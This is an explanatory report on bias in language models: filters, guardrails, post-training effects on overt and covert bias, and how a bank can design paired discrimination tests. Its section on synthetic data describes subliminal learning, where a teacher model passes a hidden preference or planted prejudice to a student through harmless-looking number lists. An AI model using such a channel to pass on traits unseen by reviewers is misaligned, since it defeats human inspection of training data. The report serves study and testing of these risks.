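Blocklists cannot distinguish offensive uses of a word from harmless ones. A word that one speaker uses as an insult can be ordinary when another uses it, and words about sex appear in medical advice, court rulings and articles about marriage law. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that C4's blocklist had removed and grouped them by subject. Only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and the rest included documents on science, health, law and politics. In small samples of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

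The blocklist also removed some groups' writing far more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a program, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, that guesses a text's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the program labelled as African American English, 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English.

These figures date from 2021, and later work revealed a weakness in them. Deas and colleagues used the same program on C4 and had native speakers check some of the results. The speakers found features of African American English in 45% of the texts that the program had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of the texts it had rated most likely. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So some of the text counted in the 42% was not dialect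 at all, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

Newer filters still have this problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters over more than 200,000 web texts, half in African American English and half in mainstream white English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which made them more likely to delete those texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference source, so favoring text that resembles an encyclopedia does not always put a dialect at a disadvantage. We can't work out from average scores how many texts a developer would lose at a given threshold. The African American English texts were also about a third shorter on average, and the filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gives longer documents higher scores, so length may explain part of the difference.

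That filter also favored text from wealthier places. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Each effect was small. For example, the average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high. But by their estimates, the combined effects would put a school in a fully rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $150,000 about 12 points below an equally large city school where the figures are 70% and $600,000. Location, money and the other features they measured explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers still scored well.

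Filters differ in whether they remove mentions of women more or less often than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier collected about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in web text and counted how many each of seven filters removed. They separated Westerners from people they call "post-colonial", who come from formerly colonised countries or belong to minorities such as African Americans.

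| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
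| Quality filter, popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklists and most of the classifiers make women slightly rarer in training text. The C4 blocklist, for example, lowers their share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters do this systematically, but the quality filter based on popular web pages raises women's share to 24.7%, because it removes so many mentions of men. The shortage of women in the original text is a much bigger problem than any reduction these filters cause.

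African American English is a similar case. By Deas and colleagues' count, it made up 0.11% of C4's documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Switching the blocklist off would therefore still leave a developer with almost no text in the dialect.

Filters do change which women and which speakers remain in the training text. Among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Removing those mentions may well be reasonable, and it probably weakens an association between women and sex. The African American English that remains is a poor sample of how people talk. In the filtered C4, about 12% of the documents that the program labelled as African American English overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts that did have features of the dialect, the native speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native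 speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, so a model trained on this text learns the dialect partly from advertisers. A bank has to test the chatbot itself to find out whether customers who write in the dialect get worse answers.

### Guardrails flag the same groups

A bank doesn't control pretraining filters, but it does choose its guardrails, which seem to make some of the same mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues tested Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge on sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, and counted how often each guardrail also classified them as unsafe.

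| Group mentioned | C4 blocklist | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

If a bank's guardrail behaves like this, some customers will get refusals that others don't. For example, if the guardrail blocks a customer's question about how to change the name on an account after a gender transition, the customer gets a refusal even if the model would have answered well.

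The table doesn't prove that this would happen, though. The C4 list consists mainly of sexual words, so a rate of 99.3% means that nearly all the sentences about Central Americans in this sample contained one. The guardrails may have reacted to those words rather than to the nationality. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the sentences about women and transgender people. The audit did not replace "Honduran" with "Danish" in the same sentence, which would have separated the two explanations. As it stands, the table is better evidence that guardrails react to sexual words than that they react to groups.

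Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it.

Those percentages are probably too high for flagged text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are more likely to be borderline. Also, only two students judged the sentences, and they disagreed on 15% of them. Even half that rate of false alarms would be a serious problem for a bank that blocks every message its guardrail flags.

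### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. This text can be free of abuse and still pass on stereotypes. If a model writes "he" for 94% of its engineers, the next model trains on text with the same imbalance.

A model can also pick up another model's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

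The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way that depends on accidents of that model's internal structure. The student has the same internal structure, so training it to produce the same numbers also moves it towards the state that produced them, which includes the liking for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to the internals of two small models before making the teacher and student copies. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried some hidden meaning, such as a nine suggesting cats because they are said to have nine lives. Reading the training text more carefully would therefore not help much, because it may contain no meaning to find.

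*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues in its title that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on the same lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose whole model was trained named it 3% of the time. With far more lists, training the whole model also passed on the preference, so LoRA makes the effect much stronger but is not its only cause.

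Researchers have also shown the effect for social bias, but only under artificial conditions. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave teacher models a prejudice. Students trained on the teachers' harmless-looking text then gave more stereotyped answers about groups such as Muslims and poor people. The students were open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. The teachers' stereotypes were also stronger than an ordinary model's, and the experiment does not show whether milder ones would pass to a student in the same way.

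For a bank, the risk is probably greatest when it tunes an open model, using a lightweight method like LoRA, on replies written by another copy of that model. The bank could check the replies for insults and count the pronouns but still miss a preference passed on in this way, so it would have to test the tuned model.

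## Training a model to answer fairly, and what that leaves behind

Because filtering leaves most stereotypes in a base model, developers rely on post-training to keep them out of its answers. This works well on direct questions, but much less well on requests that don't appear to be about prejudice. A model can disagree that women are bad at managing people, then suggest that the husband in a married couple, rather than the wife, should lead a workshop on management.

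### What raters can and cannot correct

Much of post-training works by comparing replies. Suppose someone asks a model whether immigrants are bad at repaying loans. One reply agrees, and another explains that a person's origin doesn't determine whether they will repay. Human raters prefer the second. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate model to predict which replies raters would prefer, then adjusts the language model towards replies that the separate model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

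Raters judge one reply at a time, so they miss lopsided pronouns for the same reason that filters do. A rater has no reason to mark down either "the engineer checked his drawings" or "the engineer checked her drawings". So the model can learn to write that women make equally good engineers and still use "he" for an engineer 80% of the time.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of bias. Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group or asks the model directly about it. Covert bias appears when the prompt only implies the group, for example through dialect or a word-association task.

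Post-training removes some bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association intact, and that this association still drives the model's decisions. The evidence for this is strong for some cues but weak for others. The problem may not be specific to bias. In December 2026 the interpretability team at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour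 only in narrow contexts.

### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence of covert bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and say what they think the speakers are like. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became a sentence beginning "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". The results were similar when the tweets in the two dialects weren't translations of each other, and no prompt in either test mentioned race.

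The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. An earlier draft, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists each model's top five adjectives. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the only cue was dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

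Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match the writers to jobs. The jobs the models linked least to African American English mostly needed a university degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they linked to it most included cook, soldier and guard. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

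The researchers tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice.

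To measure the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. People had rated each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the top adjectives for them rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

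So feedback widened the gap between what the model said about African Americans and how it judged their dialect. The figures don't show that feedback made the covert bias worse, although Hofmann and colleagues come close to claiming this in their discussion. The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-3.5 is a later model and may differ from GPT-3 in other ways. Still, they point out that the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, which likely explains the result.

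All of these models are now old, and no bank makes decisions based on a single tweet. But customers write to chatbots in their own dialects, and testing a model's opinions directly would not show how it responds to those dialects.

### Passing the direct test

GPT-4 did very well on the direct tests of bias of its time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it questions that could not be answered from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

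They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a word-association test that works without access to a model's vectors. The prompt lists some words and tells the model to write one of two labels after each, for instance "girl" or "boy" after school subjects. The score for that topic is

score = share of "girl" labels on humanities + share of "boy" labels on sciences − 1

In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In another run, with the labels "black" and "white", it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gave a score of 1.

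Responses to 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes showed bias for everything tested except Asian and Hispanic names. The bias was weaker for African names than for the word "black", and it was positive for sexual orientation.

A second test measured bias in GPT-4's decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a discussion on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the discussion on weddings. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black names for a secretary's job and candidates with White names for an executive's. The bias shrank when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 recommended science for a female student in 91% of its answers and humanities in 100%. A tool that ranks applicants against one another may therefore discriminate more than one that considers each alone.

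The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-association prompts. Post-training had evidently taught them to refuse some decisions about people, but a bare list of words did not trigger those refusals.

A word-list test is only useful if it predicts something that matters. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. That probably overstates the link, because Bai and colleagues put the word list and then the decision in the same prompt, and wrote the decisions to match the word lists. A model that has just paired Ben with "office" might well make a decision that fits that pairing.

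Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives their training another chance to affect the answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-association test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
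|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The Claude result is better evidence of reasoning's effect because it compares one model with reasoning on and off. In a further experiment, reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant words. So reasoning probably helps some models recognise a stereotype and correct for it, without changing the underlying associations. Apsel and Jones warn that such models may only have become better at this particular test.

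These models are more than a year old, but the reasoning setting still matters to banks. A bank that turns reasoning off to make its chatbot reply faster should test the chatbot with reasoning off.

### Llama 3 before and after post-training

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need the same model before and after it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta whose base and post-trained versions share the same pretraining.

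The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In the indirect version, the model gets two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and has to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the direct version, it rates how far it agrees that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or unpleasant and pleasant adjectives. An unbiased model would never agree with the direct statement, and in the indirect version it would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

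| Prompt | Base model | After post-training | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (overt bias) | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect (covert bias) | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly removed the overt bias but greatly increased the covert bias. Sun and colleagues propose that this happens because "black" can mean a race or a colour. When a prompt is clearly about race, the post-trained model represents "black" as a race, which triggers the caution it learned from raters. When the prompt is only a list of words, the model represents "black" as a colour, so it doesn't apply that caution and relies on its associations instead.

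They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. A model passes each word through a series of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer adjusts the word's vector to fit its context. The researchers saved the vectors for "black" and "white" from the indirect prompts. They then gave the model a new question, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and overwrote the placeholder's vector with a saved one. If the saved vector carried the meaning "colour", the answer "color" should become more likely. Their measure, averaged over the layers, was

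score = change in probability of "color" − change in probability of "race"

Post-training moved the plain words "black" and "white" away from race and towards colour. In the base model, their score was −0.022, close to an even mixture of the two meanings. In the post-trained model, it was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 measured when the prompt said to treat the words purely as colours. Names like DeShawn and Jake scored −0.345 in the post-trained model, so it could represent race when the cue was clear.

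If that was the cause of the covert bias, making race more salient should reduce it. The researchers first replaced the vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors from the phrase "Race: black and white". Covert bias in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18.

They also trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, which reduced covert bias to 42.4% and lowered overt bias as well. But when the training changed all layers or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer to about 17% of questions in a separate bias test, up from 0.7% before. When it changed only the early layers, the figure was 3.7%.

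The 8B model is also a weak test of the explanation, which depends on learned caution that switches on when race is obvious. Even after post-training, the model showed overt bias on 61.1% of the direct prompts, against 8.1% for the 70B model, so it had little of that caution. The 431 examples are ambiguous evidence too. Many of them state that Black and White employees are treated differently because of bias, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as teaching it what the words mean. Swapping the vectors is a better test, but it had a smaller effect.

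### People or colours?

The indirect prompts may measure what a model associates with colours. English speakers talk of black moods and white lies, so a model could pair "black" with "awful" without any reference to people.

Sun and colleagues ran two variations that help to settle this. When they told the 70B model to consider the words purely as colours, it paired "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the original 91.4%. When they replaced "black" and "white" with racial names, the figure was 38.5%, which slightly favours the Black names, since 50% is neutral. Apsel and Jones found something similar with words for skin tone. Reasoning barely changed the scores for "dark" and "light" but cut those for race and guilt the most, probably because a list of words about crime makes the racial meaning obvious.

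Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. That standard is fair for text that customers will read, because a customer is entitled to be offended if a bank's assistant keeps pairing "black" with weapons, whatever its vectors represent. But it is a poor guide to how the model would treat a Black customer. The objection is mostly right there, so the 91.4% should not be quoted as a measure of hidden prejudice against Black people.

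The objection doesn't apply to the finding that GPT-4 pairs boys with science, or to the dialect experiments, since a tweet about a bad dream contains no colour word. It also doesn't refute Sun and colleagues' more general idea that a model's caution can only help if something in the prompt triggers it.

Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may simply reflect more consistent answers. Base models are bad at following instructions, so some of their answers are close to random, which pulls any score towards 50%. Post-training reduces this randomness and would strengthen any lean that was already there.

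### When the résumé states the group

Post-training has had a very different effect on hiring decisions with explicit cues. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 177 American occupations.

For each occupation they generated 100 candidates from public labour statistics and wrote a résumé for each. They made eight copies of every résumé, which differed only in a short block that stated the candidate's sex, race and whether they had a disability. Each model then saw 400 pairs of résumés per occupation, or 70,800 in all, and picked one candidate from each pair. The two candidates always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the weight of each factor:

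log(odds of picking candidate 1) = β₁ × (difference in sex) + β₂ × (difference in race) + β₃ × (difference in disability) + … + terms for education, experience, grades and skills

Across the 20 post-trained models, the weight for being a woman was 0.119. Between two otherwise identical candidates, the odds of a model picking the woman would be e^0.119, or 1.13, so it would pick her about 53% of the time. The weight was 0.079 for being Black, −0.066 for being disabled and 0.122 for each year of education. Being a woman therefore helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being disabled hurt about as much as having six months less education.

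All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. On average the models penalised disabled candidates, but some favoured them.

Ten of the post-trained models had a base version for comparison. The chances below are calculated from the weights in those matched models, for a candidate whose rival differs only in the trait.

| Candidate | Weight, base | Weight, post-trained | Increase in weight | Chance of being picked, base | Chance of being picked, post-trained |
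|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (against a man) | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black (against White) | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled (against non-disabled) | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The percentage increases look large because the base models' weights were close to zero, meaning those models hardly responded to anything on the résumé. Post-training also raised the weights on qualifications, by 235% to 352%. It may therefore be fairest to compare each trait with something a recruiter cares about, such as grades. Being a woman was worth 0.18 standard deviations of grades before post-training and 0.25 afterwards. For Black candidates, the figure rose from 0.13 to 0.19. The disability penalty fell relative to grades, from 0.24 to 0.18, even though disabled candidates lost more jobs because of it.

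Applicants without work experience did worse, which matters for graduate recruitment. The résumés listed general skills under past jobs, so candidates who had never worked had no skills listed. For these candidates, the post-trained models gave women a smaller advantage, and the disability penalty grew from −0.072 to −0.121 (about 11% lower odds).

Wang and colleagues compare these results with field experiments on human employers, who gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models appear much less biased against both groups, and they tend to favor Black applicants. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one.

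### Why disability might be different

To find out why disabled candidates did not gain the way women and Black candidates did, Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 post-training examples about safety from Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gaps were wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race.

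They also measured how each stated trait affected the larger Olmo 3 model's tendency to pick a candidate. By the final layer, post-training had shifted this effect in favour of women and Black candidates and against disabled candidates.

This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups whose equality is defended in their training examples, but it is only a correlation from one family of models. A shortage of a third would explain a smaller advantage more naturally than an outright penalty, and nobody has yet retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappears. Wang and colleagues also suggest other causes. Disability law in the United States requires employers to make adjustments for disabled workers, whereas employers must usually ignore race and sex, and text about adjustments may present disabled workers as a cost.

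### Stated and implied cues

Sun and colleagues found that post-training strengthened negative associations with "black", while Wang and colleagues found that it strengthened an advantage for Black candidates. Both results can be true because the cues were different. A résumé that says "Black or African American" is clearly about race, so it engages whatever the model learned about race in post-training, while the word "black" beside "grenade" and "walkman" may not engage it. The difference in models is unlikely to be the main reason for the contrast, since Wang and colleagues' matched pairs include a close relative of the Llama model that Sun and colleagues used. But the tasks also differed, and nobody has run one hiring test with both kinds of cue on the same base and post-trained models.

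Names fall in between. Llama 3 leaned slightly towards Black names in the word lists, but GPT-4 steered people with Black names towards lower-status jobs. Audits have found that hiring bias changes between generations of models, so GPT-4's age may be part of the reason.

Dialect is the clearest case of an implied cue, and even models trained on human feedback showed bias against Black speakers when responding to it. If a bank adds "I am a Black woman" to a customer's message and finds that the chatbot answers just as helpfully, it still won't know how the chatbot answers a customer who writes "I ain't got my card yet".

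Evidence on implied cues of disability is missing. The résumés used by Wang and colleagues stated the disability outright, but many real applicants don't mention theirs, and a recruiter or a model may infer it from a two-year gap or from voluntary work for a charity for the deaf.

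## Designing a test that can show discrimination

A bank can check whether an AI system treats groups differently by running a paired test. It sends the system two inputs that differ only in a cue to a person's group, such as the same complaint signed with two different names, and compares the outputs. A single pair means little because a model's answers vary, but thousands of pairs can reveal a lean towards one group. The design matters as much as the number of pairs, since using a different cue or always presenting candidates in the same order can reverse the result.

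### The experiments on human employers

Economists used this method on people long before anyone used it on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the résumé experiment that supplied names for the word-vector tests, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, sending most employers four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly choosing one of each kind to carry an African American name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African American names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because they assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

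Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version of the experiment. They sent 83,643 applications, in pairs with one Black and one White name, to 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. In percentage points, that gap is about two thirds of the earlier one, but relative to the Black contact rate it is far smaller (9% against 50%) because these companies contacted a much larger share of applicants overall. A bank should therefore report both groups' rates as well as the gap.

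Kline and colleagues also found that the companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but individual companies differed a lot, with some favouring men and others favouring women. An average across all jobs could similarly hide discrimination by a bank's screening tool that favours men for trading jobs and women for jobs in human resources.

Both experiments measured only the first contact from an employer, so they could not detect bias at the interview. A bank's test likewise covers only the stage and inputs the bank includes.

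### The decision, the groups and the cue

The bank needs to name one decision or service to test, because "Is our chatbot biased?" is too vague. Suppose its assistant reads complaints about charges and decides which ones go to a human specialist. The bank can test whether the assistant refers the same complaint less often when it comes from one group than from another.

The bank then chooses the groups to test and, for each group, a cue that the product would receive in real use. Names can signal race and sex, but other groups need other cues. Kline and colleagues signalled age through dates of birth and graduation, and sexual orientation through membership of an LGBTQ club at school. They gave some other applicants a political or academic club, to separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of listing any club.

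The choice of cue can change a test's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, a plain statement of the user's race, African American English, and earlier chats by real users from that group. The right answer never depended on the user's race.

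Three models and three kinds of advice made nine combinations. In eight of them, two cues for race showed bias in opposite directions, and the difference between the cues was larger than chance would explain. The same was true of cues for gender in eight of the nine. A test with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and many of the differences for names were close to zero, but a bank that tested only one cue could easily report the wrong direction.

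The disagreement arises partly because models recognise some cues much more often than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black cues, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the plain statements, 9.7% of the messages in dialect and between 8.6% and 35.6% of the names, depending on the list. Cues also change other parts of the prompt, since dialect alters the wording of the whole request and an earlier chat adds a lot of text on another subject.

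A model can treat a group differently without identifying it. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. A worse answer affects the customer in the same way whether it resulted from inferred race or from grammar alone.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use and reporting the results for each one separately. For the complaints assistant, that would mean always testing dialect, and also testing names if the product passes the account holder's name to the model.

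### Names and social class

A name can also suggest how rich or well educated someone's parents were. If a model treats Lakisha worse than Emily, it may be reacting to race, to class or to both.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the mother's education recorded on birth certificates. They found little relationship between the average education of mothers who chose a name and the callbacks that name received. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each group, such as Black women's names, and found only differences that chance could explain. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because each of their 76 first names appeared on only about 1,100 applications, so they could have missed small differences.

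Neither result settles the question for language models, which are trained on far more text about each name than a recruiter has read. A bank can reduce the problem by using many names per group, including some from different social backgrounds. It can also state the same job and income in both versions of a pair, so that the model has less to infer from the name. If the gap disappears when income is stated, class was probably part of the cause. The bank would still have a problem, because the model gave one customer a worse answer when only the name differed.

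### Building the pairs

The test inputs should look like the ones the product receives. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders.

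Besides swapping the name, the researchers had to change pronouns, titles and colleges, and remove remarks that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of the applicant's husband. A bank could do the same with old complaints after removing the customers' personal details. Someone should then read a sample of the pairs, because a leftover phrase such as "as a mother of two" in a message from "Greg" could affect the result.

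Gaebler and colleagues first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of real Black, Hispanic and White applicants. Any difference could have come from the model or from the applicants' qualifications, and with 801 people the estimates were very imprecise. Paired testing keeps the qualifications equal by presenting the same application under eight identities.

### Testing the product as customers use it

The bank should send the pairs through the real product, with its standing instructions, documents, guardrails and temperature setting, and record the model version. Testing the underlying model with a prompt written for the test may give a different result.

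For *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications or circumstances. One person, usually a White man, came from an advantaged group and the other from a disadvantaged one. The researchers asked six models either to predict what would happen to the two people or to decide what should happen. The table gives the share of scenarios in which both people got the same outcome.

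| Model | Customer service, predicting | Customer service, deciding | Hiring, predicting | Hiring, deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 100% | 3% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 100% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24% | 100% | 10% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7% | 99% | 8% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

In customer service, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always predicted that one customer would fare better, but it always gave both the same outcome when it made the decision itself. A bank that asked its chatbot to guess who gets better service would learn about the model's predictions of how the world works, but very little about how it treats customers.

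The hiring figures look much worse largely because of the prompt. The researchers told the models that they had to select one candidate in hiring, but gave no such instruction in customer service. When they removed the instruction from the hiring and housing scenarios and a few in education, the share of equal outcomes in those decisions rose from 22% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 53% to 100% for GPT-5.5. A bank's test should make its tool pick one candidate if the tool has to do so in actual use, and not otherwise.

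### The order of the candidates

Forcing a model to choose creates another problem, because models tend to pick whoever is listed first. Bhargava and colleagues therefore ran every scenario twice, first with the advantaged candidate listed first and then with the order reversed. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 means it always chose the advantaged candidate and −1 means it always chose the disadvantaged one.

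In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the advantaged candidate first and −0.91 with that candidate second. The average of the two scores measures the lean towards the advantaged group, and half the difference measures the lean towards the first position:

group: (0.68 + (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ −0.11

position: (0.68 − (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ 0.80

Someone who had run only the first version would have concluded that the model strongly favoured advantaged candidates. In fact it leaned slightly the other way, and position mattered about seven times as much. All six models favoured the first candidate in hiring, and all six leaned towards the disadvantaged one once the order was balanced. (The two candidates usually differed in several ways at once, such as race, sex and age, so the scores don't reveal which of these mattered.)

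A bank whose tool compares candidates should run every pair in both orders. An order effect is also a problem in itself, since an applicant could lose a job because another file was higher on the list.

### The year, the place and the wording

Details unrelated to a group can also change how much a model stereotypes it. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had models choose among three statements about a group: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. They set a scene before each choice, such as a person living in India in 1990.

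Six models chose the stereotype more often when the year was 1990 than when it was 2030, by 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. DeepSeek v3.2's share of stereotyped choices ranged from 60.0% to 76.3% depending on the combination of country and year. Presenting the statement as gossip raised the share for five of the six models.

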